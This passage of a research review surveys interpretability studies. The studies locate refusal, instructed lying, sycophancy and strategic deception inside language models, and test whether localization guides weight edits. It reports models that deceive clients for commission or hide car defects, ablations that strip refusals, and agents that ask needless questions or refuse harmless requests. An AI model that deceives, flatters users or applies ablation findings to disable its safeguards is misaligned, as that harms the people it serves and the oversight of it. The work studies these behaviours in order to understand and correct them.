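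Zong and colleagues then built a set of MLP blocks one at a time, each time adding the block that restored the most refusals. The block for layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but by small margins. In the two SGXSTest searches, it tied for the most refusals and won on a tie-break that counted other safe answers. In the other four, it won by one refusal out of 30. On the larger set, it restored 13 refusals and the next-best block restored 11.

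The same block came first in six searches, which is better evidence than any one of these margins, although searches on the same model aren't independent. Tests that copied half the network at a time don't show a common location across model pairs. In the RealSafe pair, copying all the weights in the second half restored 44 refusals out of 100, while copying the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11, restored 24. In the Llama pair, copying the first half restored 18 refusals on TwinPrompt, and copying the second half restored none.

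The blocks also interacted. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks separately restored a total of three TwinPrompt refusals, but copying them together restored 21. In the RealSafe pair, six blocks restored 24 TwinPrompt refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 19. Five of the six searches included at least one step where adding a block reduced refusals.

These results and an earlier claim that refusal depends on a tiny part of the network can both be true, because a behavior can depend on a few weights and still need many others. According to Zong and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that safety-critical regions make up about 3% of a model's parameters and 2.5% of its ranks, the independent directions in its weight matrices. Wei and colleagues looked for weights whose removal damages safety, which tests whether those weights are necessary. Copying weights into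 another model tests whether they are sufficient. One four-layer MLP block makes up roughly a tenth of the RealSafe model, and even the best one restored only 13% of the model's refusals.

### The search for a safety subspace

If safety training changed the weights along a few directions specific to safety, developers could protect those directions during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they identified the leading directions of the weight change from alignment training. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay along those directions.

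Keeping the leading directions preserved more of both the math improvement and the harmful behavior than keeping random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any kind of training more effective and have no special connection to safety.

They also compared the subspaces occupied by different weight changes and by activations on different prompts. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspaces with $k_V$ and $k_W$ dimensions, the overlap is

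$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The numerator of the overlap is the sum of the squared cosines between the two sets of vectors. The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one subspace contains the other. Activations on two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations on math problems.

This is good evidence against a large subspace reserved for safety, but it is little evidence for or against a single refusal direction. If two 100-dimensional subspaces share 99 dimensions, their overlap is 0.99, and the remaining dimension could still decide whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues chose their subspaces by how much variation each captured, and the refusal direction in OLMo-3 captures very little. So refusal could depend on a narrow signal in the activations even if safety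 has no subspace of its own in the weights.

### Testing the idea of a shared signal

Many of these findings would fit together if a large number of units wrote small amounts along one direction and later layers read the total. Write $w_u$ for the output of unit $u$ and $m$ for the direction. The model would refuse when

$$\sum_u m \cdot w_u > t$$

where $t$ is a threshold. This would explain how 67 heads can contribute to a signal that one number restores. It also explains why the Llama blocks did so little separately. If eight blocks each added 2 to the signal and the threshold were 9, no four blocks would cause a refusal, while any five would. The account works best for Qwen2.5-7B, where the restoration experiment supports it directly. Several results from other models don't fit.

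When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction at only layer 16 of OLMo-3, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%. The model began refusing 33 of the 38 requests it had answered and began answering 17 of the 62 it had refused. The ablation set the projection to zero, which may explain some of this change. If the projection is normally negative on requests the model answers, setting it to zero would raise it and could cause refusals. But all 100 requests then had the same projection at that layer, and the model still refused some and answered others, so something else must have influenced its decisions.

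Concept cones are also hard to explain with one fixed direction. The squared cosines between $m$ and five perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of the five has a squared cosine of 0.2 or less. Ablating that direction would leave at least 80% of the signal. Losing the rest could stop a refusal if the signal were only just above the threshold, but would be unlikely to stop one if the signal were far above it. A more plausible explanation is that the signal changes direction between layers, so ablating perpendicular directions could disrupt it at different stages. The refusal would still be one decision, but a direction measured at one layer wouldn't describe it completely.

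Separate signals for different kinds of refusal would explain Khindkar and Povarova's results. They consider whether two detectors might feed a shared refusal mechanism, but favor two separate circuits because the effects of ablation followed different patterns across layers. But at layer 31, ablating the features for harmful requests also made the model more compliant on questions about itself, which could mean the two paths had merged by then. The experiment used too few prompts to settle the question.

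A sum of fixed contributions also can't explain why adding a block sometimes reduces refusals. The last block that Zong and colleagues added in the RealSafe search on TwinPrompt covers layers 0 to 3. It restored two refusals when copied alone, so its contribution should have been positive, but the total fell by five when they added it to the other six blocks. Its effect depended on the weights around it, which is plausible for the earliest layers because a change there alters the input to every later block.

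Llama-3.1-8B fits the single-direction account least well. Reblitz-Richardson found that intervening on a single direction eliminated refusals of harmful requests in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B, but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. The intervention also reduced Llama's accuracy on 48 moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while intervening on random directions had almost no effect. In Llama, the direction carries only part of the decision to refuse, and it also carries information the model uses for other judgments.

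## Where lying and strategic deception are computed

A lie is usually harder to recognize from the output than a refusal, because a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be lying or may just be wrong. Researchers therefore use situations in which the model has the truth available and a reason to say something else. The prompt can tell the model to lie, or it can set a goal that deception would help achieve, such as selling a car with hidden defects. Studies of instructed lying have found a few attention heads with large effects. Studies of deception that arises from incentives have mostly located the decision in the text of the model's reasoning, and the sets of heads they report are larger in most models.

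### Twelve heads for instructed lying

In *Can LLMs Lie?* (September 2025), Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues searched for the attention heads that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needs in order to lie when told to. Their decision metric was the probability of the correct answer. One minus that probability is the lying rate when the prompt asks for a lie and the error rate when it doesn't. They kept only questions with an error rate below 10% and a lying rate above 90%.

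The search was greedy. They set each head's output to zero in turn and selected the head whose removal reduced lying most. With that head still off, they chose a second head the same way, and so on. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads lowered the lying rate to the rate of ordinary error.

General damage to the model can't explain this result, because the metric counts everything except the correct answer as a lie, so a model that produced gibberish would be scored as always lying. The search can also find some backup heads, because it chooses each head with the earlier ones already turned off. Twelve heads is an upper limit, because a greedy search can miss smaller sets.

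There is less evidence for longer answers. In one example, the model described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it described him as the founder of Amazon. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023), an earlier study of instructed lying, used the much larger Llama-2-70B-chat. Huan and colleagues report that the study patched 46 heads.

### The filler tokens before the answer

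Chat models receive a few fixed tokens between the user's question and their own answer, including a marker that ends the user's turn and the word "assistant". These tokens carry no content, but Huan and colleagues found that Llama prepares a lie at their positions.

They began with the logit lens, which applies the model's last matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to see which token each layer predicts. When they told the model to lie about Australia's capital, the late layers predicted "Canberra" at the question mark. At one of the filler tokens that followed, the late layers predicted wrong cities such as Sydney and Perth, and only the final layer predicted the next piece of the template.

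The logit lens doesn't show that the model uses these intermediate guesses, so the researchers also blocked parts of the computation on 200 prompts. A second model rated how convincing the resulting lies were. Four interventions disrupted lying:

- removing MLP blocks at the filler tokens, in roughly layers 1 to 15
- stopping the filler tokens from attending to the subject of the question, around layer 10
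- stopping them from attending to the words that ask for a lie, around layers 11 and 12
- removing the attention output at the last token, around layer 13

The model probably collects the subject and the instruction at the filler positions, combines them in the MLP blocks there, and then moves the result to the last position. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

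When the model answered truthfully, removing the same parts had little effect. Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the filler tokens specifically for lying. But besides not asking for a lie, their truthful prompts contain no instruction that changes the answer, so the filler tokens have nothing to combine with the question.

### Lying or following an instruction

The 12 heads might produce lies, or they might just carry the instruction to lie to the place where the model forms its answer. Removing them would make the model answer truthfully in either case, because it does so by default. The attention from the filler tokens to words like "lie" fits the second explanation. A test of side effects on exam questions doesn't distinguish between the two, because it used steering instead of removing these heads and included no instruction to alter the answers.

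In October 2026, Yang, Chan and colleagues (*Representations in Motion*) had the same Llama model judge statements true or false, averaged each head's activations over runs in which the model lied, and patched those averages into honest runs. Patching most heads individually had almost no effect. The heads with the largest effects were concentrated in layers 13 to 15, and patching a handful of them together recovered most of the effect on the answer. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

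This agrees fairly well with the earlier study, even though one study tested whether heads are necessary for a lie and the other tested whether their activations can induce one. The studies agree more on layers than on particular heads. Huan and colleagues plotted individual heads for Llama only in layers 13 and 15, so the heads they single out could only come from those layers.

Yang and colleagues also found that lying and honest answering share some processing. At each layer, they computed the direction that separates true statements from false ones, once for honest prompts and once for lying prompts. The two directions were nearly parallel until about layer 9, then diverged until they were almost opposite.

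They then tried a task without any falsehood. Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to identify which side the plant is on for Bob. The directions separating left from right for the two viewpoints also diverged across the layers. The largest drop in their cosine similarity from an early to a late layer averaged 1.40, compared with 1.45 for lying. The maximum possible drop is 2.

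The model may therefore use a general method to turn an answer it already has into its opposite. But Yang and colleagues patched heads only in the lying task, so it is unknown whether the heads in layers 13 to 15 also handle Bob's viewpoint. A direct test would be to remove the 12 heads and ask the model for an altered answer that isn't a lie, such as the capital of a neighboring country. If the model still named Canberra, the heads would be carrying instructions in general, not only instructions to lie.

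A model that sycophantically agrees with a user's mistake says something false without being told to lie. To compare this with instructed lying, Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked heads by how much their output changed between two kinds of prompt. For sycophancy, the user's stated belief was either wrong or right. For instructed lying, the prompt asked for either a lie or the truth. The two lists of top heads shared 25% to 40% of their members in five of seven models, and 62% and 74% in the other two. By chance, they would share about one head.

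Some heads therefore do more than pass on an instruction to lie, but in most of these models, most of the top heads for instructed lying are not among the top heads for sycophancy. The shared heads may also do more to represent what is true than to produce falsehoods. When Pandey zeroed 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B that respond both to users' errors and to false statements, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70%.

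Ranking heads by size of change is also a weak guide to which heads cause a decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lists this ranking produced for sycophancy and for judging statements (the decision for which Ahmad and colleagues found core neurons) shared 21 of 32 heads. When Pandey ranked heads by exact patching instead, the two lists shared only 3 of 15.

### Finding the moment of commitment

A model that deceives to reach a goal may reason for dozens of sentences before it acts. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, published in May 2026, measure where in that reasoning the outcome becomes likely:

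1. Run the model several times from the same situation, and keep one honest and one deceptive trace.
2. Cut the trace after sentence $k$ and keep everything up to that point, which they call the prefix.
3. Let the model continue from the prefix 50 times, and count how many continuations end in deception. The share is the deception rate $\hat p(k)$.
4. Repeat for other prefixes, and compute the change at each sentence, $\Delta_k = \hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1)$.
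5. Mark a deceptive commitment wherever $\Delta_k$ is above 0.3, and an honest one wherever it is below −0.3.

With 50 continuations, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most 0.10, so the threshold is at least three standard errors. To save computation, they searched for the first prefix with a rate above 0.5 and then examined the interval with the largest rise. They measured about 15 prefixes per trace.

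Here are three made-up traces of eight sentences, all of which end in deception:

| Rate after sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Gradual | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Likely from the start | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

In the first trace, 14 of the 50 continuations are deceptive after sentence 5 and 37 are deceptive after sentence 6. This rise of 0.46 in the deceptive fraction counts as a commitment, three quarters of the way through the trace. The other two traces contain no commitment by this definition, because the fraction rises in small steps in one and has little room to rise in the other.

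### Five environments and four models

Merrill and Srivastava built five environments in which a program can determine from the hidden facts whether the model deceived:

- In Bluff, a card game, the model deceives if the cards it plays don't match the rank it claims.
- In Maze Guide, it deceives if it recommends a move that isn't on a shortest path.
- In Investment Advisor, it deceives by recommending a product that pays the highest commission and is worst for the client.
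- In Car Sales, it deceives by concealing a known defect.
- In Offer Negotiation, it deceives by claiming a better job offer than it has.

The prompts contain no instruction to deceive, but some come close. The maze guide's stated goal is to earn more by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and the seller must choose between two listed actions, disclosing the issue or concealing it. The labels also don't measure intent, so, as the paper acknowledges, a guide that simply makes a mistake counts as deceptive.

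They collected 100,000 traces from four reasoning models, half of them deceptive.

| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive commitment | Mean position in the reasoning | Honest traces with an honest commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

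When a sudden commitment to deceive occurs, it therefore tends to come a little past the middle of the reasoning. But the mean position ranged from 48% to 81% across combinations of model and environment, and the share of deceptive traces with a commitment ranged from 2% to 82%.

The models with the fewest sudden commitments in deceptive traces have the most in honest traces, probably because the models differ in how likely they are to deceive at the start. If a model would deceive 80% of the time from the prompt alone, its probability of deceiving has to rise by only 0.2 in a deceptive trace but fall by 0.8 in an honest one. The 16% for GPT-OSS-20B is therefore not evidence that this model decides gradually. The same reversal appears within models. Qwen-7B made a sudden commitment in 82% of its deceptive maze traces and 2% of its honest ones, while Llama-8B did so in 4% of its deceptive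 negotiation traces and 71% of its honest ones.

Human readers mostly recognized the commitments. When Merrill and Srivastava showed them excerpts that stopped just before the marked sentence, the majority predicted deception in 26% of cases. Including the sentence raised that to 79%.

### The heads behind a commitment

To find the heads involved, Merrill and Srivastava took the prefix just before a commitment and compared the deceptive sentence that followed with an honest continuation of the same prefix. They ranked heads by attribution patching, then replaced the top heads' activations throughout the deceptive sentence with those from the honest one. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the deceptive sentence in the intact model, and $\ell_C$ is its value with the heads in $C$ patched, the effect is

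$$\text{reduction} = 100\left(1 - e^{\,\ell_C - \ell}\right)$$

A reduction of 50% means the typical token in the sentence became half as likely. They tried sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on heads, and kept the smallest set that reached a 50% reduction on a validation set from Bluff. They then tested the same heads on new Bluff examples and on the other environments. The table shows reductions on the new Bluff examples except in the last column.

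| Model | Heads selected | Selected heads | Random heads, same layers | Selected heads, unrelated deceptive donors | Selected heads, other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 12.4% | 32.5% | 52.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 9.1% | 34.3% | 48.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 3.8% | 34.2% | 30.7% |
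| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 25.2% | 67.1% | 77.3% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, and they keep most of their effect in environments not used to select them. It is less certain that they represent deception in particular. In the control with unrelated donors, the replacement activations came from deceptive sentences in other traces. These replacements should have had little effect if the heads mainly distinguished deception from honesty, but they produced more than half of the full effect in every model, including 67 of the 75 points in GPT-OSS-20B.

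The metric helps explain this, because it measures the probability of one exact sentence, so heads that choose the wording also score highly. A 50% reduction in per-token probability makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still deceive in other words. The gap between honest and unrelated donors is therefore a better guide to the part of the effect specific to honesty. On new Bluff examples, this gap was 25 points for Qwen-7B, 19 for Qwen-14B, 11 for Llama-8B and 8 for GPT-OSS-20B. The gap is still imperfect, because the researchers chose the heads using honest replacements and averaged the unrelated donors in groups of ten.

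The researchers tested actual deception only in Qwen-7B. For each selected head, they subtracted the average deceptive activation from the average honest one, and added this direction while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. They started from ten prefixes per environment that usually led to deception. The average deception rate fell modestly, from 63.0% to 51.9%. Because the steering stopped after 50 tokens, the model could still commit to deception later.

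### Sudden decisions with many units

A commitment profile locates a decision in the text but not in the network. In the sudden trace above, the rise from 0.28 to 0.74 is an increase of 2.0 in the log-odds of deceiving. One head could supply all of it after sentence 6, or 200 heads could each supply 0.01. The profile would be the same in both cases, and we could distinguish them only with ablations.

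Much of the suddenness also comes from the way models generate text. A model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so two runs from the same prefix can go different ways. The true deception rate before a sentence is the average of the rates after every sentence $s$ the model could write next, weighted by probability:

$$p(y_{1:k-1}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid y_{1:k-1})\; p(y_{1:k-1}, s)$$

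Suppose the model has a 30% chance of writing a sentence like sentence 6, which leads to a rate of 0.74. If the rate beforehand is 0.28, the alternatives must lead to an average rate of about 0.08. The jump then marks where a random draw selected a sentence like sentence 6 over the alternatives. The units that set the chance at 30% may have been active for many sentences before the jump, and once the sentence is in the text, every later layer and position can use it.

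Percentages can also make a set of heads sound smaller than it is. GPT-OSS-20B's 8.3% is 128 heads, 16 times as many as in Llama-8B and nearly twice the 67 counted earlier for refusal in OLMo-3. Because the researchers doubled the set at each step, the smallest number of top-ranked heads that would pass could be anywhere from 65 to 128. The decision could still be spread over much of the network, since passing required only a 50% reduction and the search left out MLP blocks.

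### Larger models and longer deceptions

None of these head-level studies covers a frontier model. The largest model in Merrill and Srivastava has about 20 billion parameters. Pandey tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only those with public weights, because the interventions require access to a model's internals.

The results at that size are a reason not to extrapolate from small models. For sycophancy, Pandey patched clean activations into a set of important heads, and separately replaced those heads' activations with averages. In Mistral-7B, patching restored 19% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt and averaging removed 13%, so the heads were both somewhat sufficient and somewhat necessary. In Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, patching restored 13%, leaving 87% of the difference unexplained, and averaging moved the metric the opposite way, by 5% and 20% respectively.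 Pandey attributes this to redundancy. But if redundancy were the only cause, averaging should change little, so the 20% shift suggests there is another cause too.

Deception over long tasks is also untested. The traces in Merrill and Srivastava average 43 to 70 sentences of reasoning and lead to one action. The sales conversations in Huan and colleagues last three rounds, and the researchers steered activations without locating heads. An agent that hides something for days would have to keep its story consistent, perhaps by deciding once and leaving a record in its notes that later steps follow, or by deciding again each time someone asks. In the first case, patching heads at a late step could miss the decision, because it would already be in the text.

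Commitment profiles could in principle distinguish the two, but they would take a lot of computation. The existing ones took about 91.5 billion generated tokens and six weeks on roughly 24 GPUs. For a long task, each of the 50 continuations would have to run until it was clear whether the deception happened, which could mean repeating days of work from every prefix.

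## Using localization to decide where to edit

In tests on facts, truthfulness, clarifying questions and refusals, the place where a model computes a behavior was more often than not not the best place to change it. So although removing 12 attention heads stops Llama-3.1-8B from lying when instructed to, retraining those heads may not be the best way for a developer to train that behavior away.

### Causal tracing and stored facts

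The first careful test concerned facts. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, replaces one fact with another by slightly changing the output matrix of a single MLP block. They chose the block by causal tracing, a form of denoising. On a prompt such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the experimenter adds noise to the university's name so that the model is unlikely to answer "Spain". Restoring the original activations at a few neighboring layers recovers some of that answer's lost probability, and the layers that recover the most appear to hold the fact.

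Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and computed two scores for each fact at several layers $\ell$:

$$T_\ell = \frac{p^{\text{restored}}_\ell - p^{\text{noised}}}{p^{\text{clean}} - p^{\text{noised}}}, \qquad R_\ell = \frac{q_\ell - q}{1 - q}$$

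The three values of $p$ are the true answer's probability on the clean prompt, on the noised prompt, and after restoration at layer $\ell$. The new answer's probability is $q$ before the edit and $q_\ell$ after an edit at that layer. The tracing effect $T_\ell$ is the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers, and the rewrite score $R_\ell$ is the share of the possible gain that the edit achieves.

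Facts were not easier to edit at layers where tracing found a stronger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation across facts between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages somewhat exaggerate the failure, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and tested erasing and strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Much of the variance was therefore still unexplained, yet tracing accounted for at most another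 3.2 percentage points.

Tracing results are more useful for choosing where to edit when averaged over many facts than for a single fact. Meng and colleagues used tracing to identify early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and ROME works well when it edits those blocks. But tracing located many of the 652 facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and editing layer 6 usually changed them anyway. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream.

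### Truthfulness edits at random heads

In February 2025, Wang and Veitch compared the best edits they could find at each location. In Alpaca-7B, a simple truthfulness edit worked much better on the 16 attention heads they chose with probes than on random heads, but an optimized edit often worked no better on the chosen heads.

They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by saying nothing. With the simple shift, the chosen heads outperformed 16 random sets by far more than chance would explain ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

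That advantage may have come from the kind of edit. The shift at each head is the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. At heads where a probe performs poorly, this difference could be mostly noise, so the shift would have little effect even if a better edit to the same heads could have a large one.

The two kinds of edit add the following to the residual stream in one layer, where $S$ is the set of chosen heads and $W_h$ maps the output of head $h$ into the stream:

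$$\text{simple: } \;\alpha \sum_{h \in S} W_h\theta_h, \qquad \text{optimized: } \;(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

In the simple edit, $\theta_h$ is the shift and $\alpha$ is its strength. In the optimized edit, training sets the shift $b_h$ to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, and the strength $a \cdot o$ depends on the outputs $o$ of the layer's heads.

When 24 randomly chosen heads were edited one at a time, five of the edits worked as well as an edit with no restriction on which heads it changed. If the sample is representative, editing any one of between 9% and 40% of the model's heads, or roughly 100 to 400 heads, would give the same result.

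Restricting the edit to one head limits where it writes, but the vector $a$ can still read all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit at one head can therefore depend on information from the other 31. This doesn't strengthen the case for the probed heads, which had the same access and did no better. One head was enough to deliver the change, but without input from the others it may not have been enough to detect when the change was needed.

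Wang and Veitch conclude that successful editing is not evidence of localization, since five heads that each control a behavior can't each be the one place responsible for it. The probed heads may still be special in another way, since editing them gave slightly better results on multiple-choice questions. Those questions measure the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers, and the answer it favors can differ from what it writes.

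### Computation and control

An editor can control a decision from a head other than the one that computes it. Suppose the log-odds of a false answer are 4, and head A contributes the full 4. Head B adds nothing on these prompts, but its output matrix can write along the same direction. Ablating A lowers the log-odds to 0, while ablating B changes nothing. Yet training B to add −8 brings the log-odds to −4, the same result as training A to add −4 instead of 4.

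A may even be the worse place to edit. If A also serves other behaviors, like the components that all six task circuits shared in Llama-3.2-3B, changing it could disturb those behaviors. Backup components could also offset the change.

Research on unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, gives mixed evidence on whether localization helps in choosing where to edit. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected parts of a model worked as well as changing specific ones. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studied removing knowledge about identities from models that process images and text, and found that the choice of layers mattered. Training only the MLP blocks with the largest tracing effects removed much of the target knowledge and kept most of the rest, while training random layers removed it only when other knowledge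 collapsed too. Attention layers also had a strong tracing peak, but training them removed almost none of the target knowledge, so tracing alone was not enough to choose which layers to train.

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows exactly which weights of an ordinary model store a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) trains knowledge into weights chosen in advance, so researchers can check a localization method against a known answer. A method that passes this test might still fail on knowledge that a model acquired in ordinary training. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats localization as only one input when choosing which weights to update.

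### Layer sweeps in two diffusion models

Most language models generate text from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily in order. Park and Jo tested whether causal tracing and fact editing carry over to two such models, LLaDA and Dream, in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (June 2026). They moved a window of four layers through each model, edited 500 facts at each window position, and compared the edits' success rates with the tracing effects for the same layers.

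The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. It was low in Dream because tracing effects fell after the early and middle layers, while edits kept working in later ones. Unreliable tracing probably doesn't explain this mismatch, because two other localization methods each had a correlation of 0.98 with tracing in Dream.

LLaDA's 0.98 and the 2023 result can both hold because the two correlations measure different things. Hase and colleagues compared facts at the same layer, while Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared layers. If every fact is easier to change in early layers than in late ones, and tracing effects are also larger early on, the averages will correlate strongly across layers, even if a fact's tracing effect doesn't predict how easily that fact changes. Neighboring windows also share three of their four layers, so there are fewer independent comparisons than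 windows.

Park and Jo also found that an edit can fail even when it is made in a good location. When the new answer was one token long, LLaDA produced it 92% of the time and Dream 97%. When it was four tokens long, the rates fell to 27% and 34%, while comparable left-to-right models still produced it 89% and 95% of the time. Park and Jo had optimized the edits only for a fully masked answer, but the model's input changes as it fills in each token. When they included partly filled answers in the optimization and kept the edit in the same layers, the rates rose to 73% and 80%.

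### Agents that ask unnecessary questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) compared localized edits with ordinary training as ways to stop AI agents from asking unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, although there is only one. The five models in the study sometimes asked such questions and sometimes acted directly.

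Each model had a direction in its residual stream that controlled the choice between asking and acting. Moving the activations along this direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, but the activations had to move well beyond their average for prompts on which the model acted. Moving them only as far as that average turned 12% to 20% of the questions into actions in four of the models.

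They also found a direction that tracks whether a request is ambiguous. In four models, this representation was correct even when the model asked an unnecessary question. Pushing the representation further toward "unambiguous" removed at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. So a probe can read information at a location where changing that information has almost no effect on the decision.

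Zavattari and colleagues then trained small weight changes on corrected examples, either in a band of layers around the controlling site or in all layers. To pass, a run had to at least halve both the number of times a simulated overseer intervened and a broader measure of the overseer's workload. It could also lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

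| Model | Localized edit, runs passed | All-layer edit, runs passed | Problem with the localized edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | none |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | never asked questions |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | lost 12 to 15 legitimate questions |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | lost 51 to 92 legitimate questions |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | reduced workload too little in two runs |

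The localized edit was clearly better only in Qwen, even though all five models had a site that controlled the decision. The Qwen result doesn't show that the location mattered, because the localized edit was compared with training every layer. Training fewer layers might have helped regardless of where they were. Training a band of the same width elsewhere in the model would test this.

The width of the band matters. Gemma couldn't learn the correction when the band covered 3 of its 26 layers. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask. It learned to ask only when necessary once the band covered 18 layers.

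Zavattari and colleagues looked for a quick measurement that would predict when a localized edit would succeed. In Qwen, the controlling direction was nearly perpendicular to a direction for question-asking style, with a cosine of 0.12. In Gemma, where the edit failed, the cosine was 0.52. They predicted that edits would succeed when the cosine was low, but the edit failed in OLMo-3, where the cosine was 0.07. Their second rule was that edits near the middle of the network would lose too many legitimate questions. Phi-4 contradicted both rules in its first run, where the edit kept enough legitimate questions but didn't reduce the workload enough. They had decided in advance when to stop fitting rules, and they didn't propose a third.

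### Refusal edits restricted to a circuit

Localization appears to help in a February 2026 study of refusal, *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu wanted models to refuse more harmful requests in a chosen category, such as crime or health, without refusing harmless ones. They scored the output channels of the MLP blocks with EAP-IG, kept the top 15% or 20%, and trained only the weights attached to those channels, which make up less than 5% of a model.

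For comparison, they trained the same type of weights without the restriction, and they also trained the lowest-ranked channels instead of the highest. Averaging their results over five categories gives these refusal rates:

| Channels edited | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Gemma-3-4B, harmful | Gemma-3-4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
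| All | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |
| Highest-ranked | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| Lowest-ranked | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |

In Llama, restricting the edit to the highest-ranked channels reduced refusals of harmless requests from 8.3% to 5.6%, without reducing refusals of harmful ones. Nearly all of this improvement came from the crime category, where the rate fell from 15.4% to 2.6%. Across the other four categories, the average was 6.5% without the restriction and 6.3% with it.

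Results in other models were also mixed. In Gemma-3-12B, the restriction raised refusals of harmful sexual requests from 65.8% to 84.0%. In Gemma-2-9B, it lowered refusals of harmful health requests from 74.6% to 66.4%.

The lowest-ranked channels seem to provide stronger evidence, because editing them in Llama produced 20 percentage points fewer refusals of harmful requests than editing the highest-ranked ones. However, Kasliwal and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit for the highest-ranked channels and reused it for the lowest-ranked ones. It may have been too weak for the lowest-ranked channels, since editing them also caused very few refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma, editing the lowest-ranked channels produced almost as many refusals of harmful requests as editing the highest-ranked ones. Outside the health category, it also caused slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests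 (3.7% versus 4.6%).

EAP-IG compared two runs on the same harmful request, one followed by a prewritten refusal opening and the other by a prewritten compliant one. The channels that differ between these runs may respond to the words of the opening rather than to whatever leads the model to refuse, so it is also uncertain what the ranking measures. Localization probably helped in some of these cases, but each result used only one random seed, which is too few to estimate how often.

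### Testing a proposed edit

A fault can come from the model's context, so the context is worth checking before editing any weights. Zavattari and colleagues first planned to study agents that repeat a question the user has already answered, which happened in 45% to 67% of episodes. The repetition stopped in both models they retested once the software showed the agent its own earlier question.

If the fault does seem to be in the weights, a proposed edit should go through these steps:

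1. Decide in advance how much the target behavior must change and how much damage is acceptable.
2. Train the edit at the proposed location and at random locations of the same size, tuning each one separately.
3. Adjust the edits' strengths until they change the target behavior equally, then compare their side effects on other tasks.
4. Test rephrased inputs and answers of different lengths.
5. Train the edited models further on unrelated data, and measure how much of the old behavior returns.
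6. Repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds.

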